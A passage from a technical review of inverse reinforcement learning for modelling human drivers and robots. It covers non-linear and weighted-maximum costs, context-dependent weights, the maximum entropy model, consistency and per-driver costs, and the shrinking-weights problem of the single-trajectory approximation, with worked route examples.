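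At balancing a pole, the policy learned with all the candidate features scored 115 out of 500, about a quarter of the score with the selected features. Baimukashev and colleagues suggest that the extra features introduced noise and spurious correlations. On two other tasks, swinging up a pendulum and a two-link arm, policies learned with the full set scored about as well as those learned with the selected features. The demonstrators were trained programs, so these experiments don't show how well the method works with inconsistent human demonstrations.

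The rule scores candidates one at a time, so it can select two nearly identical features. It also gives high scores to features that are typical of the demonstrations, whether or not the demonstrator cares about them. No selection rule can find a feature that is not among the candidates. For example, products of a car's own position and speed cannot express courtesy, because courtesy depends on the other driver.

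### Thresholds and hard limits

Non-linear features let a linear cost represent some non-linear preferences. For example, a driver may not care about the gap to the car ahead as long as it is at least two seconds. The feature max(0, 2 − gap) captures this because it is zero whenever the gap is two seconds or more. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) gives this flexibility as one reason to keep the reward linear. But if the analyst doesn't know the threshold, it becomes another parameter to fit, and the cost is not linear in it.

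A hard limit differs from a large weight because no saving in time can compensate for exceeding it. Suppose the driver in the four-route example wants the fastest route with a risk of at most 4. That excludes A and D, and C is faster than B, so the driver takes C, which isn't optimal under any positive weights. Any limit from 3.5 to just under 5 leads to the same choice, so the limit can be inferred only roughly from this trip. Inferring such limits from behaviour is a separate research problem, which *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) addresses.

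### Minimising the worst of several quantities

A driver may also take C to keep either time or risk from getting too bad. In the table below, the cost of a route is the larger of its time and its risk, first unweighted and then with a weight on each, with the time weight listed first.

| Route | Time | Risk | Larger of the two | Weighted maximum, (0.7, 0.3) | Weighted maximum, (0.3, 0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
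| A | 1 | 5 | 5 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| B | 5 | 1 | 5 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| C | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 2.45 | 2.45 |
| D | 6 | 6 | 6 | 4.2 | 4.2 |

C has the lowest unweighted maximum. If the maximum is weighted by (w, 1 − w), C is best for w between about 0.41 and 0.59, A is best above that range, and B is best below it. A driver who chooses C could therefore be minimising the larger of time and risk, or could have a hard limit on risk. Adding a route with a time of 2 and a risk of 4 would distinguish the two, because a driver with a risk limit of 4 would switch to it, while a driver who minimises the larger quantity would stay with C.

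Wilde and colleagues use this kind of cost for robot planning:

cost(r) = max(w_1f_1(r), …, w_mf_m(r)) + ρ(f_1(r) + … + f_m(r)).

The number ρ is tiny and only breaks ties in favour of trajectories that are better on the remaining features. The cost has as many weights as a weighted sum, yet for any Pareto-optimal trajectory, some choice of weights selects it. If r* is such a trajectory and all its features are positive, the weights w_i = 1/f_i(r*) select it. They make every weighted feature of r* equal to 1, so the maximum is 1. Another trajectory can do as well only if none of its features is larger than the corresponding feature of r*. Because r* is Pareto-optimal, that trajectory must then equal r* on every feature.

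This guarantee makes the weighted maximum a weak hypothesis about people. For any Pareto-optimal demonstration, some weights make it optimal, so finding such weights shows only that the demonstration was Pareto-optimal. The weighted maximum still can't explain the hesitating driver, who could have done better on every feature by overtaking gently, because no positive weights make the hesitation optimal. For smooth trajectories without active constraints, only the thin set that passes the gradient test can be optimal under a weighted maximum, so almost every recorded trajectory would still fall outside that set.

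### Planning with a weighted maximum

For continuous trajectories, Wilde and colleagues turn the maximum into an ordinary constrained problem. The planner adds a number t, requires every weighted feature to be at most t, and makes t as small as possible. This is not fundamentally harder than minimising a weighted sum.

On a graph, such as a road network, the problem becomes NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large instance quickly. With a weighted sum, a planner only has to store the lowest-cost route to each junction. With a weighted maximum, a higher-cost route to the junction may turn out better once the rest of the route is known, because it has a lower total on the feature that ends up setting the maximum. The planner therefore has to store every partial route unless another route to the same junction is at least as good on every feature and better on at least one, and there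 can be exponentially many routes to store.

In 1,000 trials on a graph with 2,000 vertices, Wilde and colleagues found that storing at most 50 partial routes per vertex was enough to bring the cost within 0.1% of the optimum. This took about 250 times as long as a standard shortest-path search, but still less than three seconds. Estimating the remaining distance to the goal cut this to less than 35 times as long.

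They also compared the two kinds of cost on four planning problems, using 200 random sets of weights for each. The gap in the table is the largest distance from a point on the Pareto front to the nearest trajectory found, with the features scaled to a common range.

| Problem | Distinct trajectories, sum | Distinct trajectories, maximum | Largest gap, sum | Largest gap, maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
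| Two obstacles | 9 | 17 | 0.49 | 0.15 |
| Three-lane road | 22 | 29 | 0.52 | 0.28 |
| Graph, total closeness to obstacles | 11 | 40 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| Graph, closest approach | 6 | 10 | 0.42 | 0.20 |

The weighted maximum found more trade-offs in every problem, but its advantage was smaller on the three-lane road. The two costs scored 0.97 and 0.95 there on another measure, the share of possible outcomes that are worse than at least one trajectory the planner found. These experiments show which trajectories a planner can produce, but whether drivers choose as if they were minimising a maximum remains to be shown. Wilde and colleagues leave learning people's preferences with the weighted maximum to future work.

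A more expressive cost can also be harder to optimise well. *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested a smoothed version of the weighted maximum on a simulated running robot with two objectives. It gave a hypervolume about 19% lower than a weighted sum did, though the paper describes the performance as comparably strong. Hypervolume measures how much of the space of outcomes the learned policies improve on.

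### Learning how features combine

One can try to learn how the features combine instead of choosing a formula such as the maximum. A neural network can represent almost any combination, but it has many parameters. Rusu, Praturu and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, propose a compromise with one parameter per feature. Their reward falls as the squared distance between a state's features and a learned target grows. In flat space, this squared distance is a sum with one term per feature, so each feature contributes separately. They measure it in hyperbolic space, which is negatively curved, so the effect of one feature depends on the values of the others.

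The first test used an artificial grid in which being near objects of two particular colours is good but being near only one of those colours is bad. A weighted sum of distances cannot represent this preference. The hyperbolic reward outperformed the linear and neural ones and did especially well with few demonstrations.

The human data came from a ceramics gallery at the Los Angeles County Museum of Art. The features were a visitor's distances to 13 exhibits and two position coordinates. The hyperbolic and linear rewards each had 15 parameters, and the neural network had 1,601. The neural network predicted the visitors' paths best, but this is weak evidence because the comparison used 18 trajectories for training and only four for testing.

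Rusu and colleagues then looked for evidence that the combinations were real. For each of the 78 pairs of exhibits, they compared the fitted interaction with how strongly approaching one exhibit was associated with approaching the other across visitors. The two measures were correlated, even after they controlled for the distance between the exhibits. This is evidence that the interactions reflect something in the visitors' behaviour, but it doesn't establish that any one visitor values combinations. The same pattern could appear if some visitors like one group of exhibits and others like another, even if a simple weighted sum describes each visitor's preferences.

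### Weights that change with the situation

A driver may keep to the centre of the lane on a straight road and cut across it in a bend. A single fixed weight on distance from the centre may not fit both behaviours, even if the driver's preferences haven't changed, because a small deviation matters less in a bend. One remedy is to let the weights depend on the situation.

In *Driving Style Encoder*, Rosbach, James and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network to do this for city driving in Hamburg. Whenever the car replans, the planner generates many possible trajectories. The network takes the features, steering and acceleration of these trajectories and predicts 15 weights for the next round of planning. Each plan still minimises a weighted sum, so an engineer can inspect the weights in use at any moment, but no single set of weights describes the driver.

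They compared the network with one fixed set of weights and with a method that sorts demonstrations into clusters, each with its own weights. During training, the average distance between the model's trajectories and the human ones fell by 78% with the network, 74% with the clusters and 60% with the fixed weights. The final errors differ less than these percentages suggest, because the network and the clusters started from larger errors.

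In the tests, the network's trajectories in sharp turns and in turns at traffic lights were 21% closer to the human ones than those of the clusters. When stopping and starting at lights, they were 13% closer than those from fixed weights fitted to that situation. In ordinary lane following, both simpler methods did better than the network, whose weights varied more than such an easy task required. Overall, the network performed about as well as a separate set of weights for each type of situation. Its main advantage is that nobody has to identify the type in advance.

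In *Context Matters*, Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025) assume that a person's trade-offs stay the same and that context changes only how much each feature matters. A robot's distance from a stove, for example, is irrelevant when the stove is cold. Their method learns a "calibrated" version of each feature that accounts for context, then learns a reward based on the calibrated features. To learn the calibration, they show people two situations and ask in which one the robot respects a given feature better.

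With simulated users, this method needed a tenth as many preference questions as other methods to reach the same accuracy, and it was up to 15% more accurate with five to ten questions. The simulated users' rewards were weighted sums of calibrated features, so they fitted the method's assumptions exactly. A study with 12 people showed that real users can answer the questions. But their answers are comparisons rather than demonstrations, and the driver in a recorded drive is not available to answer questions about each feature.

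### The price of flexibility

If a new class of costs contains the old one, its best fit to the training data is at least as good. Enlarging the class far enough makes the fit meaningless, just as adding enough features does. In the highway example, giving each of a trajectory's five segments its own nine weights would produce 45 unknowns for 30 equations, and the gradient test would no longer rule anything out.

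Flexible cost functions are also harder to fit. In the maximum entropy model, fitting a linear reward is a convex problem, as Rusu and colleagues note, so a search cannot get stuck at a local optimum that is worse than the global one, but this guarantee does not extend to neural network rewards.

Partly for these reasons, researchers still choose constant linear weights. *Learning Side-by-Side Navigation for Personal Mobility Vehicles from Human Drivers* (2026) fits such weights to data from pairs of people driving small vehicles next to each other. The model predicts which of the planner's candidate trajectories comes closest to what a driver did over the next three seconds. It gave the right candidate a geometric mean probability of about 1 in 28, compared with 1 in 44 for equal weights and 1 in 118 for chance.

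Even with a simple cost, the fitted weights can compensate for errors elsewhere in the model. The researchers therefore scored each candidate against the partner's recorded path instead of a predicted one, so that prediction errors would not distort the weights and be mistaken for preferences. They still had to change several weights after fitting, because choices at single instants did not reveal problems that build up over a whole run, such as the two vehicles swapping sides or spinning in place. The planner's final weights thus partly reflect the researchers' own choices.

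A more flexible cost can also fit the demonstrator's errors. With equal weights on acceleration and delay, the hesitating driver's trajectory costs 2 more than overtaking gently. Adding a feature that counts hesitations, with any weight below −2, makes the hesitating trajectory optimal. An automated car that minimizes this cost would then hesitate too. If the driver makes this mistake behind every lorry, the feature will even improve predictions on new trips.

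## Treating human error and variation as chance

When no weighted sum explains the demonstrations, one response is to use a more flexible cost function. A more common response is to keep the weighted sum and assume that people deviate at random from the behavior that minimizes it. Under this assumption, the hesitating driver might prefer to overtake gently but sometimes slip up. How well this works depends on whether the deviations are in fact random.

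### Errors that do and do not average out

With only a few recorded drives, the observed average of the features may be far from the driver's true average. This error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of independent drives, but other errors do not shrink with more data.

Suppose a driver's hands are unsteady, so the car wanders slightly to either side of the intended path. Over many drives, the average position converges to the intended path. But IRL averages features, and many of these are squared quantities. If the driver intends an acceleration of m at some moment and the unsteadiness adds a random error with mean zero and variance s², the average squared acceleration converges to m² + s², so collecting more drives does not remove the s² term.

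Sensor noise has the same effect and is worst for jerk, because computing jerk means differentiating position three times. Suppose a sensor records a car's position every 0.2 seconds, the interval in the roundabout data that Sun, Wu and colleagues (2020) used in *Expressing Diverse Human Driving Behavior with Probabilistic Rewards and Online Inference*, and each reading has an independent error of about 1 cm. The simplest estimate of jerk combines four successive readings and divides by the cube of the interval:

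(x₄ − 3x₃ + 3x₂ − x₁) / 0.2³.

The resulting error is about 0.07 m/s in speed, 0.6 m/s² in acceleration and 5.6 m/s³ in jerk. The smoothest possible lane change of 3.5 metres in five seconds has a peak jerk of only 1.7 m/s³. Its average squared jerk is about 0.56, and the noise adds about 31 to that in every recording, so averaging over more recordings does not remove the error. IRL would therefore give jerk very little weight in the driver's cost function. Fitting a smooth curve to the positions first removes much of the noise, but it can also remove small corrections that the driver really made.

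A short planning horizon can cause the same error on every drive. Suppose the driver behind the lorry weights acceleration and delay equally but looks only a few seconds ahead, and so counts only a quarter of each delay. Braking and following then seems to cost 2 + 2.5 = 4.5 and overtaking gently 4 + 1 = 5, so the driver stays behind the lorry. An analyst who assumes that the driver counted the whole delay will conclude that the driver weights acceleration at least three times as heavily as delay. Observing more such drives would make the analyst more confident in this mistaken conclusion.

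In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024) study demonstrators who share a reward but discount the future at different, unknown rates. More rewards fit the demonstrations when the rates are unknown, so the paper's method estimates each demonstrator's rate along with the shared reward.

More data also cannot remove the error from averaging over different preferences, which is the other reason Kuderer, Gulati and Burgard gave for the imperfect fit of their highway trajectories. Kuderer's 2015 thesis, *Socially Compliant Mobile Robot Navigation*, describes the data as 20 manoeuvres of about ten seconds each, all by one driver. Kuderer set the desired lane and speed for each manoeuvre to match how it ended, so changes in the driver's goals do not explain the imperfect fit. But the driver may still have changed lanes more abruptly in some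 manoeuvres than in others, and one set of weights can only represent a compromise. Recording more manoeuvres would give a more precise estimate of that compromise but would not bring it closer to any particular manoeuvre.

### Deriving the maximum entropy model

The standard way to model deviations as chance starts from feature matching, which requires the model's average features to equal the observed average f̄. Many distributions over trajectories satisfy this requirement. To avoid assuming anything beyond the observed averages, Ziebart and colleagues chose the one with the highest entropy, −Σ p(r) log p(r), which measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. Gleave and Toyer mention a more formal justification. If an adversary may pick the true distribution from all those that match those averages, the maximum entropy distribution minimises the expected log loss, a standard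 penalty for poor probability forecasts.

With finitely many trajectories, the problem is to maximise the entropy subject to

Σ p(r) = 1 and Σ p(r) f(r) = f̄.

The method of Lagrange multipliers introduces a number α for the first constraint and a number θ_i for each feature. Setting the derivative with respect to p(r) to zero gives

−log p(r) − 1 − α − θ·f(r) = 0.

Solving for p(r) and choosing α so that the probabilities sum to 1 gives

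p(r) = exp(−θ·f(r)) / Z(θ), where Z(θ) = Σ exp(−θ·f(r)) over all trajectories.

Kuderer derives the same formula for continuous trajectories, with integrals in place of the sums. The multipliers θ act as the weights of a linear cost, and trajectories become exponentially less likely as their cost rises. The cost is a weighted sum of features because the derivation constrains the averages of those features, not because it assumes that anyone minimises a cost.

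When the environment is unpredictable, maximising the entropy of whole trajectories would favour actions with uncertain, possibly risky outcomes. Gleave and Toyer therefore recommend counting only the entropy of the person's choices.

The formula does not give the weights themselves, and in general one has to search for them. The average log-likelihood of the demonstrations is

L(θ) = −θ·f̄ − log Z(θ),

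and its gradient is

∇L(θ) = E[f(r)] − f̄,

the expected features minus the observed ones. If the model produces too much of some feature, the search raises that feature's weight. When the gradient reaches zero, the features match, so maximising the likelihood gives the same weights as maximising the entropy.

In the four-route example, time and risk are (1, 5) for route A, (5, 1) for B, (3.5, 3.5) for C and (6, 6) for D. With both weights at zero, the model gives each route a probability of 1/4, so its average time and risk are both 3.875. A driver who always takes C averages 3.5 on both. The gradient for each weight is the difference, 0.375, so both weights rise.

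An exponential is never zero, so every feasible trajectory has a nonzero probability under this model. A trajectory that has a cost 1 higher than another is about 2.7 times less likely, and one with a suboptimality gap of g is exp(g) times less likely than the best trajectory. Gleave and Toyer note that the model therefore allows any set of demonstrations, even if no non-trivial reward makes them optimal. The model treats their suboptimality as random mistakes.

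### When matching weights exist

For finitely many trajectories, finite weights that match the features exist if and only if the observed average lies in the relative interior of the convex hull, which is the hull without its boundary (for a line segment, without its two endpoints). *Maximum likelihood estimation for discrete exponential families and random graphs* (2019) calls this Barndorff-Nielsen's criterion. Finite weights give every trajectory positive probability, so the model's average is always in the relative interior and cannot match an observed average on the boundary.

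If a driver always takes A, the driver's average is at a corner of the hull. Weights of (2, 1) make A the most likely route, and (20, 10) make it more likely still. The likelihood keeps rising as the weights grow, so a search for the best weights continues indefinitely unless one stops it or penalises large weights. The same happens with a driver who takes A half the time and B half the time, whose average of (3, 3) is on the edge between them. For such cases, *Maximum likelihood estimation in log-linear models* (2011) describes an extended estimate, which discards all trajectories outside the smallest face of the hull that contains the average and fits the model to the rest. Here it keeps only A and B and gives each a probability of one half.

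C, by contrast, lies inside the triangle ABD, so finite weights match it. In general, if no feature is redundant and all the demonstrations come from the same situation, finite matching weights exist exactly when no nonzero linear cost makes every demonstration optimal.

### A consistent driver who looks random

For the driver who always takes C, time and risk play the same role, so both weights have the same value t. Time and risk add up to 6 for A and B, 7 for C and 12 for D. The model's average total has to be 7, so the probability of A and B, which are 1 below this, must balance the probability of D, which is 5 above:

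2·exp(−6t) = 5·exp(−12t).

This gives exp(6t) = 2.5, so t is about 0.153. The table compares these weights with smaller and larger ones.

| Weights | A | B | C | D | Average time and average risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 3.875 each |
| (0.153, 0.153), fitted | 30.7% | 30.7% | 26.3% | 12.3% | 3.5 each |
| (1, 1) | 42.2% | 42.2% | 15.5% | 0.1% | 3.08 each |
| (3, 3) | 48.8% | 48.8% | 2.4% | under 0.1% | 3.01 each |

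The fitted model matches both features exactly, but it takes C on only 26.3% of trips, barely more than the 25% from choosing at random. No other weights can give C a higher probability, because the fitted weights maximise the likelihood. The model also takes D, the worst route available, on about one trip in eight, although the driver never takes it. Recording more trips makes no difference, since the average stays at (3.5, 3.5).

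The likelihood does not reveal the problem either, because L(θ) depends on the demonstrations only through their average features. A second driver who picks routes at random with the probabilities in the fitted row would have the same average, fitted weights and likelihood as the driver who always takes C. The difference is visible only in the routes themselves. In 100 trips, the model predicts C about 26 times, while the first driver takes it every time.

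### The length of the weight vector

Doubling all the weights does not change which trajectory is optimal, but it does change the probabilities in the maximum entropy model. A route that was three times as likely as another becomes nine times as likely. The ratios between the weights therefore describe the person's trade-offs, and the length of the weight vector describes how consistently the person follows them.

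Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) make this explicit in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*. They fix the length of θ at 1 and multiply the cost by a separate number β. The person acts at random when β = 0 and approaches optimal behavior as β grows. The driver who always takes C has a β of about 0.22. This driver is perfectly consistent, but the model can only account for a choice that its costs cannot explain by assigning a low β.

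The researchers tested how β changes, using a robot arm that carries a cup to a table. The robot considered three features: efficiency, closeness to the table and closeness to a laptop. After a computer-generated demonstration that kept the cup as close to the table as possible, the robot identified the right weights and inferred a high β. After a person demonstrated the same preference less precisely, it found the same weights but inferred a lower β. The last demonstration was computer-generated and optimal for keeping the cup away from the person's body, which was not one of the robot's features. The robot was then almost equally unsure about all the weights and inferred the lowest values of β, although the demonstration contained no errors.

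Bobu and colleagues use this as a warning. If β is low for every possible θ, the robot can ask for clarification or ignore the input, which is safer than confidently learning the wrong preference. But a low β does not show whether the person was clumsy or the robot lacked a feature. Nor does a high β show that the features are complete. They acknowledge that the available features may explain an input fairly well even when the person wants something else, in which case the robot treats the effect of a missing feature as slight noise. This will happen more often with more flexible cost functions. They expect that only much more input, of varied kinds, would reveal the problem.

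The fitted length can also be too large. Suppose a driver really does choose at random with the probabilities in the fitted row, and we record two trips. There is a 9% chance that both follow A. If they do, the weights grow without limit, and the model describes an erratic driver as perfectly consistent. This is a sampling error, so recording more trips fixes it.

### Different costs for different drivers

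Some of the apparent randomness in pooled data comes from drivers who are each consistent but have different preferences. Suppose half of all drivers always take A and the other half always take B. A single model can reproduce the overall traffic, but at best it gives any particular driver a 50% chance of taking A. Two sets of weights, one for each group, can predict every trip almost perfectly.

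*Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) reviews several methods for finding such groups in unlabelled data. A 2011 method by Babes and colleagues clusters trajectories by the reward that explains them, alternating between estimating which group each trajectory belongs to and refitting each group's weights. Choi and Kim's 2012 method also infers the number of groups. According to the review, most of these methods work only with discrete states, which is a serious limitation for driving.

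Sun and colleagues extended the idea to continuous trajectories. They selected 270 drives through roundabouts in Germany and the United States in which other traffic had little influence, and used 210 for training and 60 for testing. The cost had three features: deviation from a desired speed, squared acceleration and squared jerk. They compared a single set of weights with two alternatives. The first sorted the training drives into three clusters by their features and fitted weights to each cluster. The second fitted weights to each training drive separately. To predict a new driver's trajectory, it averaged the weights of the 19 training drives with the most similar features, giving closer matches more influence.

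| Cost functions | Average prediction error |
|---|---|
| One for all drivers | 9.91 m |
| One for each of three clusters | 8.67 m |
| Average of the 19 most similar drives | 6.46 m |

The clusters reduced the error by 13% and the nearest neighbours reduced it by 35%, so differences between drivers account for a good part of the mismatch, but most of it remained. Sun and colleagues suggest that people's incentives may not be weighted sums of these features.

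The number of neighbours matters because averaging over them removes real differences as well as noise. On simulated data without measurement noise, a single neighbour gave the best predictions. On the real drives, adding neighbours improved predictions, which the researchers attribute to noisy measurements and sparse data. Weights fitted to one short drive evidently reflect chance variation in that drive as well as the driver's preferences.

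More recent work has applied separate costs to much larger datasets. *HAD-Gen* (Wang, Kong and colleagues, 2025) simulates varied traffic for testing automated cars. IRL on pooled data tends to produce an average driver, so *HAD-Gen* groups vehicles from drone recordings of highway traffic by how much time each spent at low, medium and high risk of a collision. The groups contain 7,776 normal drivers, 2,297 cautious ones and seven aggressive ones. *HAD-Gen* then fits a separate maximum entropy model with ten features to each group.

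When Wang and colleagues simulated traffic with the three styles in realistic proportions, the distributions of gaps between vehicles closely matched the recordings. Speeds matched less well, peaking at about 40 m/s compared with 35 m/s in the recordings. They interpret the differences between the groups' weights as evidence that the method captures different styles. But the aggressive group's weights come from only seven vehicles, and some are hard to believe, such as the one that implies these drivers dislike speed more than any other group. Their weight vector is also about 2.7 times as long as either of the others. If the features have the same scale in every group, this means the aggressive drivers are the most consistent, but a small sample can produce long weight vectors by chance.

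Another problem with *HAD-Gen* is that it groups drivers by risk, and nothing ensures that drivers in the same group share a cost function. Sun and colleagues had already raised this objection to an earlier method, which clustered people by one set of features and fitted costs with another.

*Driving Like Yourself*, a 2026 benchmark for personalised automated driving, goes further and models individual drivers. It compares the driving styles that a reward model learns with the drivers' real styles. The learned and real styles agree closely both within and between drivers, with minor deviations in some scenarios.

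Separate costs cannot explain the driver who always takes C, because no set of weights gives C a probability above 26.3%, so no mixture of them can either.

### Separating preferences from mistakes

A method that can add cost functions freely may treat every kind of mistake as a new preference. *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes that each trajectory comes from the optimal policy for one of several rewards and infers how many there are. Under that assumption, the method must assign different rewards to a clumsy driver and a skilled one, even if they have the same goals. Newer methods therefore jointly estimate differences in preference and consistency.

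Beliaev and Pedarsani (2024) do this for known demonstrators in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*. Demonstrator i follows the weights θ + ε_i with consistency β_i, where θ is the true reward that everyone is supposed to pursue and ε_i is a personal bias. The method estimates θ, ε_i and β_i jointly, and more consistent demonstrators have more influence on the estimate of θ. Ordinary IRL on the pooled data can only do as well as the average demonstrator because it relies on feature matching.

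In a simulated grid world, biased demonstrators visited one corner too often. Ordinary maximum entropy IRL assigned that corner an especially high reward, while the new method largely removed the bias. Across 121 combinations of bias and consistency, the new method's policies scored 30.3% higher on average. The advantage was greatest when the demonstrators were consistent but biased, which is when treating errors as chance should work worst.

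However, the simulated biases were random and centred on zero, so they tended to cancel out across demonstrators. If everyone has the same bias, one cannot tell from the data whether it belongs in θ or the ε_i. Beliaev and Pedarsani acknowledge that the true reward is not the only solution, and that θ could be zero with the personal terms explaining everything. They penalise large personal terms to prevent this, but the penalty pushes any shared bias into θ, so a mistake that all drivers make would still look like a preference.

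They also combined recordings of people playing two Atari games with data from a trained program. Adding the human data raised their method's score from 768 to 910 in Space Invaders and from 8,049 to 9,336 in Qbert. A standard method that did not account for who had produced the data barely improved. The human recordings differed from the simulator in colour and frame rate, so this experiment mostly shows that modelling different sources separately helps.

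Zhu, Fang and Zheng (2026), in *TRAIL-IRL*, assign each trajectory to one of several rewards and, independently, to one of several temperatures, without needing to know who produced it. Temperature is the inverse of consistency, so choices are more random at higher temperatures. Multiplying a reward and its temperature by the same number leaves behaviour unchanged, so they fix the size of every reward. They prove that the distribution of sufficiently long trajectories determines the rewards, the temperatures and the size of each group. The proof requires a known environment with finitely many states and assumes that people's choices follow the model.

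Both the number of trajectories and their length matter. In simulations with only ten actions per trajectory, adding trajectories improved the reward estimates but hardly helped to assign individual trajectories to the right group. With 300 trajectories of 1,000 actions each, the method chose the correct numbers of rewards and temperatures in at least 90% of runs.

Zhu and colleagues also compared their method with models that had the same number of groups but a single temperature. It predicted new trajectories better in every setting, typically by 0.0006 to 0.0022 units of log-likelihood per action. Across 1,000 actions, this difference made a typical trajectory about two to nine times as probable.

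They then applied the method to 140 autumn migrations by 79 white storks. The best model had four rewards and three temperatures. Younger birds were more likely to belong to a group that migrated southwest, and older birds to one that stayed in the north. Among birds with the same reward, those with higher temperatures changed direction more and tended to be farther ahead along the route. The researchers connect this with earlier studies in which the leading storks search for rising air and the others follow. If that happened here, some of the behavior modeled as random is a purposeful search that the rewards do not describe.

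## Replacing the average over trajectories with the most likely one

Fitting a maximum entropy model means comparing the observed average of the features, f̃, with the model's expectation, E[f(r)], every time the weights change. On a highway, the expectation is an integral over every path the car could take:

E[f(r)] = ∫ p(r) f(r) dr.

Each of Kuderer, Gulati and Burgard's highway trajectories has 30 free numbers, so computing the average by trying only ten values of each number would mean evaluating 10³⁰ trajectories. When the cost is quadratic, p(r) is a normal distribution and the average has a formula. But several of the nine highway features are not quadratic, including the inverse square of the distance to the nearest vehicle and the squared curvature of the path, which has the car's speed in its denominator.

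Another option is to draw random trajectories from the model and average their features. Kuderer did this for pedestrians but considered it computationally very expensive, since every change in the weights calls for new samples. The 2015 highway algorithm uses a single trajectory instead:

E[f(r)] ≈ f(r_θ),

where r_θ is the trajectory with the lowest cost under the weights θ, and therefore the most likely one. Kuderer elsewhere calls this a Dirac approximation, after the distribution that puts all its probability on one point. Later driving research adopted it too, including *Personalized Adaptive Cruise Control and Impacts on Mixed Traffic* (2021) and *A hierarchical behavior prediction framework at signalized intersections* (2021).

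### The 2015 algorithm

As Kuderer sets it out, the algorithm has seven steps:

1. Predict how the other vehicles will move in each recorded manoeuvre, assuming that they keep their lane and speed.
2. Compute the features of the recorded trajectories and average them to get f̃.
3. Start with arbitrary weights.
4. For each manoeuvre, fix the car's initial position, velocity and acceleration, set the desired lane to the one nearest the end of the recording, and find the lowest-cost trajectory under the current weights.
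5. Average the features of these optimised trajectories to get f(r_θ).
6. Move the weights in the direction of f(r_θ) − f̃.
7. Repeat from step 4 until the weights converge.

Each round needs only one optimisation per manoeuvre, so 30 rounds with 20 manoeuvres need 600. The optimiser makes small improvements to an initial guess, so it may stop at a local minimum. Setting the desired lane from the recording helps by keeping the search close to the manoeuvre the driver chose.

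Kuderer acknowledges that the shortcut treats the demonstrations as "in fact generated by minimizing a cost function", so it gives up the randomness that let the maximum entropy model accommodate imperfect demonstrations. In an earlier chapter of the same thesis, Kuderer writes that the approximation "does not handle non-optimal demonstrations well", and pedestrian trajectories learned with it passed for human less often than those learned by sampling. Kuderer still judged it suitable for learning individual driving styles on highways.

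### What the updates minimise

The exact method maximises the log-likelihood, L(θ) = −θ·f̃ − log Z(θ). If the lowest-cost trajectory dominates Z(θ), the sum of exp(−θ·f(r)) over all trajectories, then Z(θ) is roughly exp(−θ·f(r_θ)), and so

L(θ) ≈ θ·f(r_θ) − θ·f̃.

The right-hand side is the negative of the suboptimality gap. Its gradient is f(r_θ) − f̃, which is the direction in step 6. (A small change in θ also changes r_θ, but this has no first-order effect on the lowest cost, because r_θ minimises the cost.) The 2015 algorithm therefore searches for the weights with the smallest gap.

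The gap is proportional to the length of θ, so halving all the weights halves the gap, and setting them to zero removes it, whatever the driver did. If f̃ lies in the interior of the convex hull, no other weights have a gap of zero, so θ = 0 is the only minimiser. The exact likelihood avoids this problem because zero weights make all trajectories equally likely, which is usually a poor fit.

Machine learning researchers call this objective the perceptron loss. In tutorial slides, LeCun (2006) warns that it doesn't prevent the costs of all answers from becoming almost equal, but adds that it works pretty well in practice, particularly if the form of the model rules this out. A weighted sum with unrestricted weights still allows almost equal costs.

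Suppose the driver always takes route C, which has a time and a risk of 3.5 each, and the search starts at weights of (1, 1) with a step size of 0.1. Routes A and B, with features (1, 5) and (5, 1), tie for the lowest cost, and the algorithm always breaks ties between them by picking A.

| Updates so far | Weights (time, risk) | Lowest-cost route | Next change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 1) | A | (−0.25, +0.15) |
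| 1 | (0.75, 1.15) | B | (+0.15, −0.25) |
| 2 | (0.9, 0.9) | A | (−0.25, +0.15) |
| 3 | (0.65, 1.05) | B | (+0.15, −0.25) |
| … | … | … | … |
| 18 | (0.1, 0.1) | A | (−0.25, +0.15) |
| 19 | (−0.15, 0.25) | B | (+0.15, −0.25) |
| 20 | (0, 0) | all tied | |

Route A takes less time than C but has more risk, so the update lowers the weight on time and raises the weight on risk. That makes B the best route, and the next update does the opposite. The choice keeps alternating between A and B. Each pair of updates lowers both weights by 0.1, so both are zero after 20 updates. Requiring non-negative weights would not help, because C has a positive gap under all such weights except when both are zero.

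If the updates continue, the weights move in a cycle around zero that repeats every 12 updates. During each cycle, the lowest-cost route is A five times, B five times and D, the worst route, twice. Averaged in these proportions, the features of A, B and D equal those of C, so the algorithm matches the driver's features over the whole cycle, although no single set of weights in the cycle does. The average features match in any long run in which the weights stay bounded, because the weights are a running total of the differences between the chosen features and f̃.

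The shrinking is not peculiar to this example. With a step size of η, one update changes the squared length of the weight vector to

|θ|² − 2η·gap(θ) + η²|f(r_θ) − f̃|².

The weight vector therefore gets shorter whenever the gap is larger than η/2 times the squared mismatch in features. If f̃ is in the interior of the hull, the gap is at least |θ| times the distance from f̃ to the hull's boundary. If the mismatch also stays bounded, the vector keeps shrinking until its length is comparable to the step size. A smaller step size slows the shrinking but leaves even smaller weights.

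Demonstrations on the boundary cause different problems. For a driver who always takes A, the exact maximum entropy weights grow without limit, but the approximate updates stop as soon as A has the lowest cost. If the weights start at (1, 1), they stay there if the tie goes to A and end at (1.4, 0.6) if it goes to B. The final weights therefore depend on the starting point and on how the software breaks ties.

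If a driver takes route A half the time and route B half the time, f̃ is (3, 3), and equal weights make both routes optimal, so the gap is zero. But a single trajectory has features (1, 5) or (5, 1), never (3, 3), so with a constant step size the weights swing between (1, 1) and (0.8, 1.2) forever.

### Normalisation and margins

The simplest way to exclude zero weights is to fix the length of θ. Zattoni Scroccaro, Atasoy and Mohajerin Esfahani (2023), in *Learning in Inverse Optimization*, require it to be 1. This does not change which decisions are optimal. For the driver who takes C, the smallest gap is then the distance from C to the nearest side of the hull, which is the line from A to B. The weights are perpendicular to that line, so they are equal. Requiring the weights to sum to 1 also gives equal weights here.

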